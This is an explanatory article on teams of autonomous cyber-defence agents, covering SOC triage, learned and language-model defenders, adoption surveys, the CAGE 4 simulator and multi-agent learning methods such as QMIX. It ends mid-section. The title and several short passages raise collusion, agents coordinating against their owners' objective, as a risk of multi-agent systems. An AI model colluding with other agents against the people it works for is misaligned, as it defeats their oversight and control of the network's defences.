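# Teams of autonomous agents in cyber defence: how they coordinate, and when they might collude

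## What do autonomous defensive agents do, and why would a network need several?

An autonomous defensive agent, or defender, is a program that watches part of a computer network, judges whether what it observes is part of an attack, and acts on that judgement without a person choosing each step. Its actions range from fetching more log data to wiping a machine. Large organisations run thousands of machines, often in networks they deliberately keep separate, so researchers and security companies have begun to build teams of defenders. A team has to divide the work and share what its members find. It can also fail in ways a single defender cannot, including through collusion, where some of the agents coordinate against the objective their owners gave the system.

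Autonomous defensive agents take over some of the work people do in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems, investigate alerts and respond to intrusions.

### From alert to response

Suppose an employee types a password into a fake login page. The attacker signs in to the employee's workstation, runs a script with an administration tool built into the operating system, and then tries the same password on a file server. These steps leave log entries on different machines. Many SOCs gather those logs in a SIEM (security information and event management) platform. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes how the platform compares the entries with rules and with a baseline of normal activity, and raises an alert when something looks unusual. Security software on the workstation may react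 first. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, asked SOC staff what triggers a response. Alerts from endpoint software, which runs on individual machines, were named by 86%, automated SIEM alerts by 78%, reports from users by 77%, and evidence that their own staff had gone looking for by 63%.

The next step is triage, a quick decision about whether an alert deserves attention. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) describes the alerts that reach a SOC as mostly noise. In the example, the organisation's real administrators also use the administration tool every week, so a rule strict enough to catch the attacker will also flag them, and a looser rule will miss the attacker. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, teams more often collect too much than too little, and the many false positives that result lead to "alert fatigue", in which analysts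 miss a real incident or reach it late.

If triage doesn't dismiss the alert, somebody investigates where the login came from, which other machines the account has touched in the last hour, and whether the script downloaded anything. Centralised logs let an analyst answer these questions without signing in to each machine, and they preserve the evidence if the attacker deletes the local copies. The investigation should establish how far the intrusion has spread, because a response that deals with the workstation but overlooks the file server leaves the attacker in the network.

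Then the SOC responds. It can isolate the workstation from the network, which stops the attacker from spreading but also keeps the employee from working. It can remove the malicious process, which is less disruptive but fails if the attacker has left a second way in. It can restore the machine from a clean image, which deletes whatever the attacker installed, along with any unsaved work and a lot of evidence. It can also block traffic between two parts of the network, which protects the part the attacker hasn't reached but interrupts legitimate traffic on the same route. The stolen password still works after all four, so someone must also revoke it.

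Rice and colleagues point out that each of these responses has a downside even when the alert was false. The machine goes offline whether or not an intruder was on it. CAGE Challenge 4 (CAGE 4), a public simulated network for testing teams of defenders, models these downsides. Restoring a host occupies a defender for five steps of simulated time, removing a process takes three, and analysing a host takes two. The simulator also deducts one point for each restore, described in its code as a flat penalty for the host's downtime.

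A little arithmetic shows what follows for automation. Let *p* be the probability that the host really is compromised, *h* the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and *c* the cost of responding. Responding pays, on average, when

*p* × *h* > *c*.

In an invented example, restoring a host causes 1 unit of harm through disruption and prevents 20 if the host is compromised, so it breaks even when the probability of compromise is 5%. If only one alert in fifty is real, restoring on every alert causes 1 unit of harm to prevent an average of 0.4. If an investigation raises the probability to 30%, the same restore prevents an average of 6. But an intrusion can spread between hosts in minutes, so the longer the investigation takes, the less harm is left to prevent. A defender has to choose between acting and investigating repeatedly, faster than a person could, and usually on poor evidence.

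### Playbooks, learned defenders and language-model agents

The oldest form of automation is the playbook, a fixed list of actions that software carries out when a specified event occurs. The software that runs playbooks is called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). In the example, a playbook might quarantine the machine and revoke the user's credentials if endpoint software flags a known malicious script. The Australian Cyber Security Centre presents playbooks as a way to free staff for harder problems and says that they will never replace human responders. It also warns that a badly configured platform may mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident and isolate machines that the organisation needs. Rice and colleagues describe production systems in which playbooks already isolate or reimage a machine on a matching signature, with no person involved.

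A playbook is predictable, and its author can read it line by line, but it only covers situations that somebody foresaw. Learned defenders are meant to overcome this limit. They are programs that find their own rules through trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Nearly all the research uses three terms from that field.

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A playbook is a policy written by a person. A learned defender's policy is usually a neural network, which often outputs a probability for each possible action instead of a single action, such as 70% for analysing the host and 30% for restoring it.

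A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each step to represent what the designers want. In CAGE 4, the reward consists of penalties for work that simulated users lose, services they cannot reach, damaging actions that the simulated attacker completes, and the restores mentioned above. Scores are therefore negative, and the best defender has the score closest to zero.

An *episode* is one complete run from a starting situation to an end point, 500 steps in CAGE 4. If *r*₁ is the reward after the first step, *r*₂ after the second and so on, the total for the episode is

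*G* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₅₀₀.

Training runs many episodes and adjusts the policy after each batch to make actions that tended to precede a high total more likely. The resulting policy does well on *G*, but *G* is only as good as the rewards it adds up. If the designers forgot to penalise destroying evidence, for example, training would not discourage a defender from doing it.

Nobody can train such an agent against live intrusions on a working network, because it would make thousands of damaging mistakes while learning. Evidence about learned defenders therefore comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks, and a policy that does well in a simulator may not work as well on a network whose users and attackers behave differently.

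A third approach, the language-model agent, uses a large language model already trained on general text. The agent receives its goal in ordinary words, then repeatedly plans, calls a tool such as a log search, reads the result and revises the plan. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with classical monitoring, which checks fixed thresholds on a fixed set of data streams. An agent with memory can widen the search to related users, hosts and processes when a first finding warrants it. In the example, it could start from the flagged script, pull the account's recent logins, find the attempts on the file server and recommend isolating the workstation before an analyst had opened the alert.

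Agents also differ in how much they may do on their own. Lazer and colleagues use a five-level scale of autonomy. At level 0 a model answers a single request, at level 2 it uses tools along preset paths, and at level 4 it plans, acts and learns continuously. They rate the security risk as higher at each level because the behaviour becomes harder to predict and audit. The same language model can be at level 1 in one SOC and level 3 in another, depending on which tools its owners connect and whose approval it needs.

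The three kinds can also work together. For example, a language-model agent may investigate an alert and then run a playbook that a person wrote beforehand, which keeps the final action predictable even if the agent's reasoning was not.

### Why several, and why perhaps one

The simplest reason to use several defenders is that organisations split their networks into segments and restrict the traffic between them, so that an intruder in the sales office cannot easily reach the payroll server. A single defender that could see and control every segment would need access through all of those barriers, and an attacker who took it over would gain the same access. A defender inside each segment needs less access and can keep working if an attack, or the SOC's response to one, cuts the segment off.

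Several defenders can also cover a large network better than one because they can repair machines in parallel. A restore in CAGE 4 occupies a defender for five steps, so a single defender that performs one action at a time could not act elsewhere until it finished.

Using several agents also reduces the number of actions each learned defender has to choose from. In a network with five segments and 50 possible actions in each, a single policy that chooses an action for every segment at once faces 50⁵, or 312.5 million, combinations, while five separate policies face 50 choices each. A single policy could reduce its choices to 250 by acting in only one segment per step, but then it couldn't work on several segments in parallel. Lazer and colleagues report a version of this argument from Oesch and colleagues, who want each agent to handle one stage of defence, or a narrow part of one, because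 this shrinks the set of possible actions, makes training simpler and matches how SOCs already divide the work.

SOCs divide the work, often across company boundaries. Crowley notes that organisations often hand monitoring to an outside provider, either for nights and weekends or as a first line that escalates to internal staff. Some keep incident response inside the SOC, and others have a separate team for it. Some monitor industrial equipment with entirely separate infrastructure. Each of these groups has its own tools and permissions, so a single agent working across them would need all their owners to agree on what it may access or change.

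Learned defenders mostly divide a network by place, with one agent per zone and much the same set of actions for each. Each agent can miss an attack that crosses between zones. Language-model agents more often divide the work by task, with one agent for triage, another for investigation, and a coordinating agent that routes the subtasks. An early mistake can then pass from one agent to the next.

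That first failure is one reason to use a single defender. In the example, the workstation shows an odd script and the file server shows a few failed logins. Neither is alarming alone, and a defender that sees both is much more likely to connect them than two defenders that see one each. Human SOCs have the same problem. In Crowley's survey of 69 senior security executives, the most common answer for the biggest barrier to making full use of their SOC was a lack of visibility across the whole enterprise, at 24%. The most common SOC structure was a single centralised one, at 33%. Splitting the view among several agents recreates the problem unless they share what they observe, which takes time and bandwidth and gives an attacker another target for tampering.

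A single agent is also easier to hold to account, because there is only one log of decisions to read and no second agent that might undo its work. Lazer and colleagues observe that systems of several agents typically operate with more autonomy than single agents, and they list collusion and cascading failures among the risks of agentic systems.

The case for several agents looks weak for a small network under one owner, where a single agent or a handful of playbooks may well be enough. It is much stronger where there are real barriers between segments and the owners are separate, because a single defender can hardly see the whole network there. The arguments about action counts and narrow jobs concern design, though, and experiments are needed to show whether a team's gains in speed and simplicity outweigh its loss of shared view.

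### What organisations have deployed

Learned defenders are still at the research stage. Rice and colleagues, who audited CAGE 4 in November 2026, know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, and the surveys they cite also place the field at that stage. A company could be running one without disclosing it, but people who work closely with these systems would probably have heard of a sizeable deployment.

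Language-model agents are in use, but it is hard to find out how widely. The highest figure comes from a November 2026 poll by the security start-up Strike48, reported in Infosecurity Magazine. Strike48 surveyed 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US, all at organisations with at least 200 employees and a security operations function. Of these, 74% said they had deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May. Only 30% of teams let agents act with high or full autonomy. Another 23% let them act within defined boundaries, and 47% have a person carry out each action or approve it first.

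These figures come from a vendor, and a doubling in about six months is reason to doubt them. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports that a poll from the previous month by another vendor, the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint, found active deployment in only 25% of security teams. Adoption cannot have tripled in four weeks, so the two companies must have asked different people or defined deployment differently.

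Surveys by organisations that do not sell agents are a useful check, though they cover AI use more broadly. Crowley, whose survey for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, drew 444 responses, found that 79% used some AI or machine-learning tool and that 36% had made such tools part of a defined SOC workflow. The rest of the users worked with them individually, often without an agreed way of checking the output. Because the 36% covers every kind of AI, the share of SOCs with agents built into their routine was presumably lower as of mid-2026. The SANS Institute's *AI Use in Cybersecurity Jumped From 50% to 78% in a Year* (2026) reports a second survey, of 536 practitioners. In it, 27% called their AI deployment mature production, and 63% reported significant shortcomings in AI for threat detection and response, up from 45% a year earlier. Google and Microsoft were among the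 sponsors, so this survey is not fully independent of vendors, but a sponsor has little to gain from the 63% figure.

An older survey by the professional association ISC2 (2025) found that 30% of the professionals surveyed had integrated AI security tools. Active use was highest, at 37%, in organisations with more than 10,000 employees. ISC2 defined these tools loosely enough to include both generative AI and "agentic AI for automatic action".

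The surveys support the claim that a substantial minority of SOCs use language-model agents in some form, mostly with a person making the final decision. They provide much less evidence about teams of agents. The closest figure is Strike48's finding that 49% of respondents use agents for more than one purpose, which could describe a single agent with several jobs. Strike48's co-founder Tim Leehealy argues for dividing the work. He told Infosecurity Magazine that "a single prompt can't carry an entire triage process" and that the SOCs that reach autonomy break it into narrow jobs and fixed steps. He was giving his own opinion, and his company sells to those SOCs, but his view agrees with what Oesch and colleagues recommend for quite different reasons.

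## How is a team of defenders modelled and tested?

To train a team of defenders, researchers need a mathematical description of the problem and a simulated network where the defenders can learn by trial and error. The standard description is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Researchers usually compare trained teams on a simulated network called CAGE 4.

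### The Dec-POMDP

A Dec-POMDP describes a team whose members share a single reward but each see only part of the situation. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the agents' actions in it, so earlier events matter only through their effect on the present state. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the model by the elements in the table, which also lists their counterparts in CAGE 4.

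| Element | Meaning | On the network |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, *I* | The members of the team | Five defenders |
| States, *S* | Everything that is true of the network at one moment | Which hosts the attacker controls, which services run, what the firewalls block, how many steps each unfinished action still needs |
| Actions, *A*ᵢ | What agent *i* can choose; one action from each agent makes a joint action **a** | Analyse, clean or restore a host, set up a decoy, block or allow traffic |
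| Transition probabilities, *T*(*s*, **a**, *s*′) | The chance that joint action **a** in state *s* leads to state *s*′ | The chance that an exploit works, that a user falls for a phishing email, that the attacker turns to a particular host |
| Shared reward, *R*(*s*, **a**) | One number per step, the same for every agent | Penalties for lost work, unreachable services and successful attacks |
| Observations, *O*ᵢ | What agent *i* can see, with a probability for each observation in each new state | Alert flags on its own hosts, with some false alerts and some missed attacks |
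| Discount factor, γ | A weight between 0 and 1 on later rewards | How heavily a future outage counts against one now |
| Horizon, *H* | The number of steps until the end | 500 |

In each step all the defenders choose their actions at the same time, and each relies only on the history of what it has itself done and observed. The network then moves to a new state, the team receives one reward, and every defender receives a new observation. A solution is a joint policy, meaning one policy per defender. The best joint policy has the highest expected value of

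*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + … + γ⁴⁹⁹*r*₅₀₀.

With γ = 1, this is the plain total for the episode, which CAGE 4 uses as the score. Training usually uses a slightly lower γ. Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues tried 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 with one learning algorithm on CAGE 4 in *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, and 0.99 worked best. The choice matters because a restore disrupts work now but prevents damage later. At γ = 0.99, a penalty twenty steps away still counts for 82% of its size. At 0.6, it counts for less than 0.01%, so a defender would have almost no reason to accept an interruption to avoid it.

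The attacker and the ordinary users follow fixed scripts, so the model includes their behaviour in the transition probabilities instead of treating them as agents. If the attacker learned and had its own reward, the problem would become a partially observable stochastic game. Amato describes the Dec-POMDP as the special case of such games in which every agent has the same reward.

Because the defenders share a reward, none can gain at a teammate's expense. Experiments on this model can therefore show miscoordination, where agents with the same aim get in each other's way. They are poorly suited to studying collusion, because no subset of the team has a separate aim. The whole team may still pursue a reward that differs from what the network's owners wanted.

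### Four difficulties in training a team

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of defenders. Rigoni and colleagues count more than 80 actions for most CAGE 4 defenders and more than 200 for the one with the largest area, which gives the team of five over 8 billion joint actions at every step. If each defender has its own policy, none has to choose among all these joint actions, but the policies must still work well together. The number of possible joint policies, with one policy per defender, grows even faster. For example, a defender that sees only "alert" or "no alert" and can only restore or wait can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different histories over three steps. It therefore has 2⁷ = 128 possible policies, and a team of five such defenders has 128⁵, or about 34 billion, joint policies. A fourth step raises that number to about 4 × 10²².

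Finding the best joint policy for a team is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential. Finding the best policy for a single agent that sees the whole state takes only polynomial time. These are worst-case results, and researchers working on realistic networks don't expect to find the best joint policy anyway. They use learning algorithms to look for a good one instead.

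Much of the extra difficulty comes from how little each defender sees. If every defender could see the full state, each could work out the best joint action and carry out its own part. In a segmented network, a defender has to guess what its neighbour has seen and how it will respond. Remembering past alerts helps a little, since a second alert on the same host is more significant than the first. Amato warns that a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history.

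A defender's teammates also change while it learns, a problem researchers call non-stationarity. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that each agent influences both the environment and how the others learn. Suppose that early in training the headquarters defender rarely cleans its machines, so a defender in the next zone learns to block traffic from headquarters. A few thousand episodes later, the headquarters defender has improved, and the block stops only legitimate users. The neighbour now has to unlearn the block, and its earlier experience is misleading.

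A shared reward doesn't show which defender earned it. Suppose one user in a high-priority zone cannot work, a penalty of ten points, and one user at headquarters cannot work, a penalty of one. All five defenders receive −11, including one that has just removed an intruder from a third zone. Delays make this credit assignment problem worse, because the benefit of a restore may arrive thirty steps later, mixed with the results of everything the other defenders did in the meantime. Rigoni and colleagues tried rewarding each defender for its own zone, and also tried a blend of individual and shared rewards. Under both schemes, the defenders learned more slowly and scored lower than with the shared reward alone. The researchers suspect that defenders with few duties got too little feedback.

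### CAGE Challenge 4

CAGE 4 comes from TTCP (The Technical Cooperation Program), a defence research partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The *Call for Submissions* from Australia's defence science agency, DSTG, gives the release date as 20 February 2024 and the end of the competition as 10 May. The organisers wanted to know whether teams scale better than single defenders. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues write in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that single learned agents had proved useful but had significant limits in large enterprise networks.

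In the fictional setting, a military base coordinates drone patrols, which a hostile country wants to disrupt. Four networks connect through the internet. Deployed Networks A and B each have a restricted zone and an operational zone. The headquarters network has a public access zone, an administration zone and an office network. Staff control the drones from the contractor network, which has a single zone.

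Five defenders (blue agents) protect this layout. One defends each of the four deployed zones, a fifth covers all three headquarters zones, and the contractor network has no defender. The simulator randomises each episode, so a defender can't memorise a single layout. Every zone gets one to six servers and three to ten user machines, each with one to five services.

A defender sees only its own area. In the format that TTCP documents for learning algorithms, a defender with one zone receives 92 numbers per step. One gives the mission phase, and 27 identify the zone and compare its firewall settings with the intended policy. Another 32 are alert flags, one for suspicious processes and one for suspicious connections on each of 16 possible hosts. The last 32 carry four 8-bit messages from teammates. The headquarters defender receives 210 numbers because it has three zones. CAGE Challenge's *Monitor*,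 part of the official documentation, notes that the simulator keeps no past record for the defender, so a defender without its own memory loses each alert one step later.

#### The attacker and the users

The attacker (red agent) starts on a random machine in the contractor network. The defenders can clear it out of their own zones, but they can never end the attack because it always keeps a foothold in the contractor network. It can also enter a zone when a user falls for a phishing email or connects to a compromised service. Each zone holds at most one red agent, which may control several hosts.

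In the official evaluation, red follows a script. It picks a host it knows about and chooses its next action using fixed probabilities, which Rice and colleagues list. On a host it has already scanned, it tries an exploit with probability 50%, checks for decoys with 25% and looks for more machines with 25%. On a host it fully controls, it explores further with probability 50% and otherwise chooses with equal probability between Impact, which stops a service, and Degrade, which makes users' work on the host fail more often. Once it has mapped the zone, it chooses only between Impact and Degrade on such a host, with probability 50% each.

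Red can scan a host in one step with a 75% chance of raising an alert, or in three steps with a 25% chance. It then takes four steps to exploit the host, two to gain full control and two to carry out Impact, so it needs at least nine steps to get from discovering a host to its first Impact there. Getting out of the contractor network can take much longer. In a demonstration run in *Monitor*, with idle users and a defender that only watched, red first gained access to a server in Restricted Zone A at step 127.

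Each host has a simulated user (green agent), which at each step chooses at random between working locally, connecting to a service and doing nothing. The documentation for the agent's code, CAGE Challenge's *EnterpriseGreenAgent*, gives a default 1% chance of a false alert per action. If the two active choices take up two thirds of the steps, a zone of ten hosts produces roughly 33 false alerts per episode. Local work can also trigger a phishing email, also with a default chance of 1%.

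#### Phases, durations and penalties

Every episode has three phases. In Phase 1, all missions have the same low priority. The missions in Deployed Network A become urgent in Phase 2A, and those in Deployed Network B become urgent in Phase 2B. Each phase changes which zones should be able to communicate. For example, Operational Zone A should connect only to Restricted Zone A in Phase 1, and should be isolated from all other zones in Phase 2A. The defenders automatically receive the new communication policy for each phase and can block or allow traffic to match it.

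The times for restoring, removing and analysing were given earlier. Setting up a decoy takes two steps, and blocking or allowing traffic takes one. A decoy is a fake service that no legitimate user touches, so any contact with it reveals the attacker. Defenders cannot cancel an action once it has started, and Rice and colleagues found that the simulator silently discards any order to a defender that is still busy. The observation described in the documentation does not show whether a defender is busy, so a defender that relies on it has to count its own steps.

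The team loses points when a user's local work fails, when a user cannot reach a service, and when red completes an Impact or a user connects to a compromised service. The table gives the points lost per event, in that order.

| Zone | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Contractor network | 0 / 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Restricted Zone A | 1 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 3 |
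| Operational Zone A | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Restricted Zone B | 1 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Operational Zone B | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 |

The penalty for a lost piece of work is the same whether the attacker broke the host or the defender took it offline to restore it. In Phase 2A, the penalty for one user being unable to work in Operational Zone A equals the penalty for ten at headquarters. Failed connections in that zone carry no penalty in that phase, so its defender can close the firewall completely without losing points, though the attacker can still get in by phishing a user inside the zone. Each restore adds a one-point penalty to those in the tables.

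TTCP ranked the entries by their average total reward over 100 randomised episodes of 500 steps. Each entry had to finish all 100 episodes within three hours on a modest cloud server, which left about a fifth of a second per step for the simulator and all five defenders combined. This limit suits small neural networks and hand-written rules much better than language models that reason before acting.

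### Should the defender restore the host?

Suppose an alert points to a server in Operational Zone A. By the rule given earlier, a restore is worthwhile when the probability of compromise times the harm prevented exceeds the disruption it causes, or *p* × *h* > *c*. Assume, for illustration, that the user tries to work locally in half of the five steps that the restore takes, and that restoring a compromised server prevents ten Impact actions.

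In Phase 2A, each piece of lost work costs ten points and so does each Impact:

With *c* = 5 × ½ × 10 + 1 = 26 and *h* = 10 × 10 = 100, restoring is worthwhile if *p* is above 26%.

In Phase 1, each costs one point:

*c* = 5 × ½ × 1 + 1 = 3.5 and *h* = 10 × 1 = 10, so restoring is worthwhile if *p* is above 35%.

The defender should restore on weaker evidence in Phase 2A than in Phase 1, even though a restore loses over seven times as many points. The penalties for lost work and for an Impact both rise tenfold, but the one-point penalty for restoring stays the same, so it falls from a large share of the restore's total penalty to a small one. Without the one-point penalty, the threshold would be 25% in both phases.

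The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. Users choose among three actions at random, so they probably attempt local work closer to a third of the time. In a sample step printed in another part of the documentation, CAGE Challenge's *Agents*, 14 of 48 users attempted it. If a third of users do so at each step, the thresholds fall to about 18% and 27%.

The number of Impacts matters more. Red would need about 40 steps to complete ten on a fully controlled server in a zone it has mapped, if it worked on nothing else. But it chooses among all the hosts it knows, so ten is a high estimate. With four, the thresholds rise to 65% in Phase 2A and 88% in Phase 1, and with two, a restore would not be worthwhile even if the defender were certain. Impact also succeeds only on servers that run a particular operational service. However, the example leaves out other harms that a restore would prevent,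 including degraded work, users connecting to a compromised service and red moving on to other hosts.

The defender could also investigate first. Analysing the server takes two steps, in which red can complete at most one Impact, a loss of ten points in Phase 2A. If the analysis were always right, waiting for it would lose 10*p* points on average and avoid losing 26 × (1 − *p*) points to needless restores. Investigating first would then be better than restoring immediately whenever *p* was below about 72%. Real analyses are less reliable, which lowers that threshold.

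A learned defender does not do this arithmetic explicitly, but training pushes its policy towards whatever the penalties favour. Setting a penalty at ten rather than three therefore affects how readily it takes machines offline. This kind of reward, which combines many hand-picked penalties and incentives, is called a dense reward. It helps agents explore a complex environment, but *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that it can bias them towards worse and potentially riskier solutions.

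### What the simulator leaves out

CAGE 4 gives defenders only a few ways to respond to an intrusion. They cannot revoke a stolen password, disconnect a single host while leaving it running, save evidence before wiping a machine, phone the user or ask a person for approval. The stolen password from the fake-login example has no counterpart in CAGE 4, because the defenders have no accounts to manage.

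The simulator also gives defenders little evidence. An alert is a flag on a host, with no log entry or script to examine, so the simulator tests how a team acts on alerts much more than how it judges them. False alerts come from simulated users who act at random, at a fixed rate, at all hours. On a real network, a software update might set off the same false alert on two hundred machines at once, and a defender that had learned to treat simultaneous alerts as a spreading attack would respond very badly.

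The scripted attacker is persistent but doesn't adapt. It chooses actions with the same probabilities even when the defenders become predictable, and it never waits for the phase in which an outage would do the most damage. Its purpose is to stop services, and the penalty tables don't cover stolen data, so an intruder who quietly copied the payroll records and left would barely lower the defenders' score. A good score is therefore evidence that a team can keep services running against one kind of attacker. Researchers would need other tests before trusting the same team against espionage or ransomware.

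In CAGE 4, the defenders themselves are also safe from attack. None of the red actions in TTCP's list takes over a defender, feeds it false observations or forges its messages. On a working network, software with permission to wipe machines and close firewalls would be an attractive target. A CAGE 4 score does not measure how well the other four defenders would cope if an attacker controlled the fifth.

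## How do several agents learn to defend a network together?

Teams of defenders learn by adjusting several policies at once from a single shared reward. The general methods differ mainly in how much information each defender's training includes about its teammates. Two designs made for computer networks, H-MARL and KEEP, add knowledge about security work and how machines connect.

A small example helps to compare the methods. Defender A guards an office zone and defender B guards a server zone. An intruder controls one machine in each zone and can use either machine to retake the other. Each defender chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to restore the compromised machine in its zone or wait. If both wait, the intruder does 10 points of damage. If only one restores, the intruder eventually retakes that machine and does 7 points of damage. If both restore, the intruder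 is removed and does no damage. Each restore also carries a points penalty for disruption. The table gives the team's total reward when this penalty is small and when it is large.

| | Restore costs 1 point | Restore costs 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | −10 | −10 |
| Only one restores | −8 | −11 |
| Both restore | −2 | −8 |

In both columns, the total is highest when both defenders restore. When the penalty for restoring is small, a restore by A raises the total by 2 points if B waits and by 6 if B restores. When the penalty is large, a restore by A raises the total by 3 points if B restores but lowers it by 1 if B waits.

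### Independent learning

In independent learning, each defender learns as if it were alone and treats its teammates as part of the network. A common version is independent Q-learning (IQL). Each defender keeps an estimate *Q*(*o*, *a*) of the total reward it can expect after observing *o* and taking action *a*. Wiebe, Al Mallah and Li (2023), in *Learning Cyber Defence Tactics from Scratch with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule for updating it after each step:

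*Q*(*o*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*o*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*o*′, *a*′)].

Here *r* is the reward received, *o*′ is the next observation, γ is the discount factor, and the max term is the estimated value of the best next action. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. If A's estimate for restoring is −9, a restore brings a reward of −11 with no later rewards, and α is 0.1, the new estimate is −9.2. The defender usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random in case its estimates for the other actions are wrong.

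Suppose restores are expensive and B restores with probability *q*. On average, A then receives

−11 + 3*q* for restoring and −10 − *q* for waiting,

so restoring looks better to A only if *q* is above 25%. If both defenders currently favour waiting and pick at random 20% of the time, each restores 10% of the time. A averages −10.7 for restoring and −10.1 for waiting, so it learns to keep waiting. B learns the same, and the team stays at −10 when it could have had −8. With cheap restores they don't get stuck like this, because restoring looks better to A at every value of *q*.

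Independent learning does scale well. As Wiebe and colleagues note, it has no central learner that could become a bottleneck as the team grows.

### Dividing up the team's value

In a simulator, designers can train defenders on information that the defenders won't have later. This is the idea behind centralised training with decentralised execution. A central program learns from every defender's observations and actions, but each trained defender acts only on its own observations.

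Value decomposition applies this to Q-learning. The central program estimates the value of a joint action, *Q*ₜₒₜ, in a form that still lets each defender find its own best action. The simplest form, the value decomposition network (VDN) of 2017, is a sum:

*Q*ₜₒₜ = *Q*_A(*o*_A, *a*) + *Q*_B(*o*_B, *b*).

Training adjusts both terms until their sum matches the shared reward. Afterwards, A takes the action with the highest *Q*_A and B takes the one with the highest *Q*_B, and together these actions give the highest sum. Having separate terms also makes credit assignment easier. If a restore in B's zone always improves the shared reward by 3 whatever A does, training attributes the improvement to B's term.

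But VDN has to give A's restore a single value, whatever B does. With cheap restores, the true improvement is 2 or 6, depending on whether B restores. If the training data contain all four combinations equally often, VDN learns a value of 4 and predicts totals of −11, −7 and −3, when the true totals are −10, −8 and −2. Every prediction is wrong, but restoring still gets the higher value. With expensive restores, the true improvement is −1 or 3, and VDN learns an average weighted by how often B restored, −1 + 4*q*. This is positive only if *q* is above 25%, the same threshold as for independent learners.

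QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the sum with a neural network *f* that also sees the full state *s*:

*Q*ₜₒₜ = *f*(*Q*_A, *Q*_B, *s*), with ∂*Q*ₜₒₜ/∂*Q*_A ≥ 0 and ∂*Q*ₜₒₜ/∂*Q*_B ≥ 0.

The condition is that the team's value must not fall when either defender's individual value rises, so each defender can still choose by its own values. QMIX can exactly represent the case where A's restore is worth 2 points in one situation and 6 in another. It cannot represent the case where A's restore raises the team's value if B restores but lowers it if B waits.

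QMIX's choice then depends on the training data. If each defender restored half the time, the closest fit (by squared error) gives −8 for both restoring and about −10.7 for everything else, so both restore. If each restored only 10% of the time, the fit gives −10 for both waiting and about −10.8 for everything else, so both wait. The choice changes when each defender restores about 15% of the time in training. QMIX is therefore less likely than VDN to settle on waiting, though it still can.

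### The CyMARL comparison

Research on distributed intrusion response began with narrower problems than finding an intruder inside a network and deciding which machines to wipe. Wiebe and colleagues recount that in 2007 Kotenko simulated hand-written defenders against flooding attacks, in which many machines overwhelm a service with traffic. Defenders that shared their filter settings reacted faster than those that did not. In *Distributed Response to Network Intrusions Using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Malialis and Kudenko trained a team of agents to throttle flooding traffic selectively without communicating.

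Wiebe and colleagues worked on that problem with CyMARL, a training environment that extends CybORG, the simulation software underneath CAGE 4. Two defenders protect nine machines, five in a user zone and four in an operational zone. At each step, the team loses 0.1 points for each compromised user machine, 1 for each compromised ordinary operational machine and 10 if the main operational server is compromised. The scripted attacker has one of three goals: to spy on the machines it reaches (confidentiality), to tamper with their files (integrity) or to start a process that uses up their computing time (availability).

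The researchers trained IQL and QMIX five times each in every scenario, for two million steps per run, and compared them with hand-written defenders. They then repeated the comparison with an extra action that sets up a decoy service. The table gives each mean score followed by its standard deviation.

| Attacker's goal | IQL | QMIX | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | −26.2 ± 5.5 | −23.0 ± 2.5 | −66.0 ± 24.3 |
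| Integrity | −24.4 ± 5.4 | −16.8 ± 2.7 | −33.0 ± 20.8 |
| Availability | −15.9 ± 3.8 | −17.5 ± 4.7 | −23.1 ± 18.9 |
| Confidentiality, with decoys | −19.8 ± 4.2 | −25.1 ± 7.1 | −67.6 ± 24.0 |
| Integrity, with decoys | −18.2 ± 3.9 | −16.8 ± 3.5 | −31.9 ± 20.7 |
| Availability, with decoys | −14.5 ± 3.0 | −11.6 ± 2.8 | −21.4 ± 17.0 |

Both learned teams did better than the hand-written team in every case, even though the hand-written defenders received precise signals from the simulator's true state. However, the hand-written rule was weak because it used one turn to monitor and another to restore, which gave the attacker time to move to a new machine.

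The two learning methods performed similarly. QMIX did better in four of the six tests, but the gap was larger than both standard deviations only in the integrity test without decoys. Wiebe and colleagues explain that their game doesn't require explicit coordination, since each defender works in its own zone and can hardly affect the other's. In the terms of the example, the rewards are close to a simple sum, which independent learners can handle. Wiebe's 2023 master's thesis, *Learning Cyber Defence Tactics from Scratch with Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, covers a range of network sizes. It reports a clearer advantage for centralised learning and finds that this approach copes better with added complexity.

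### Policy gradients and the shared critic

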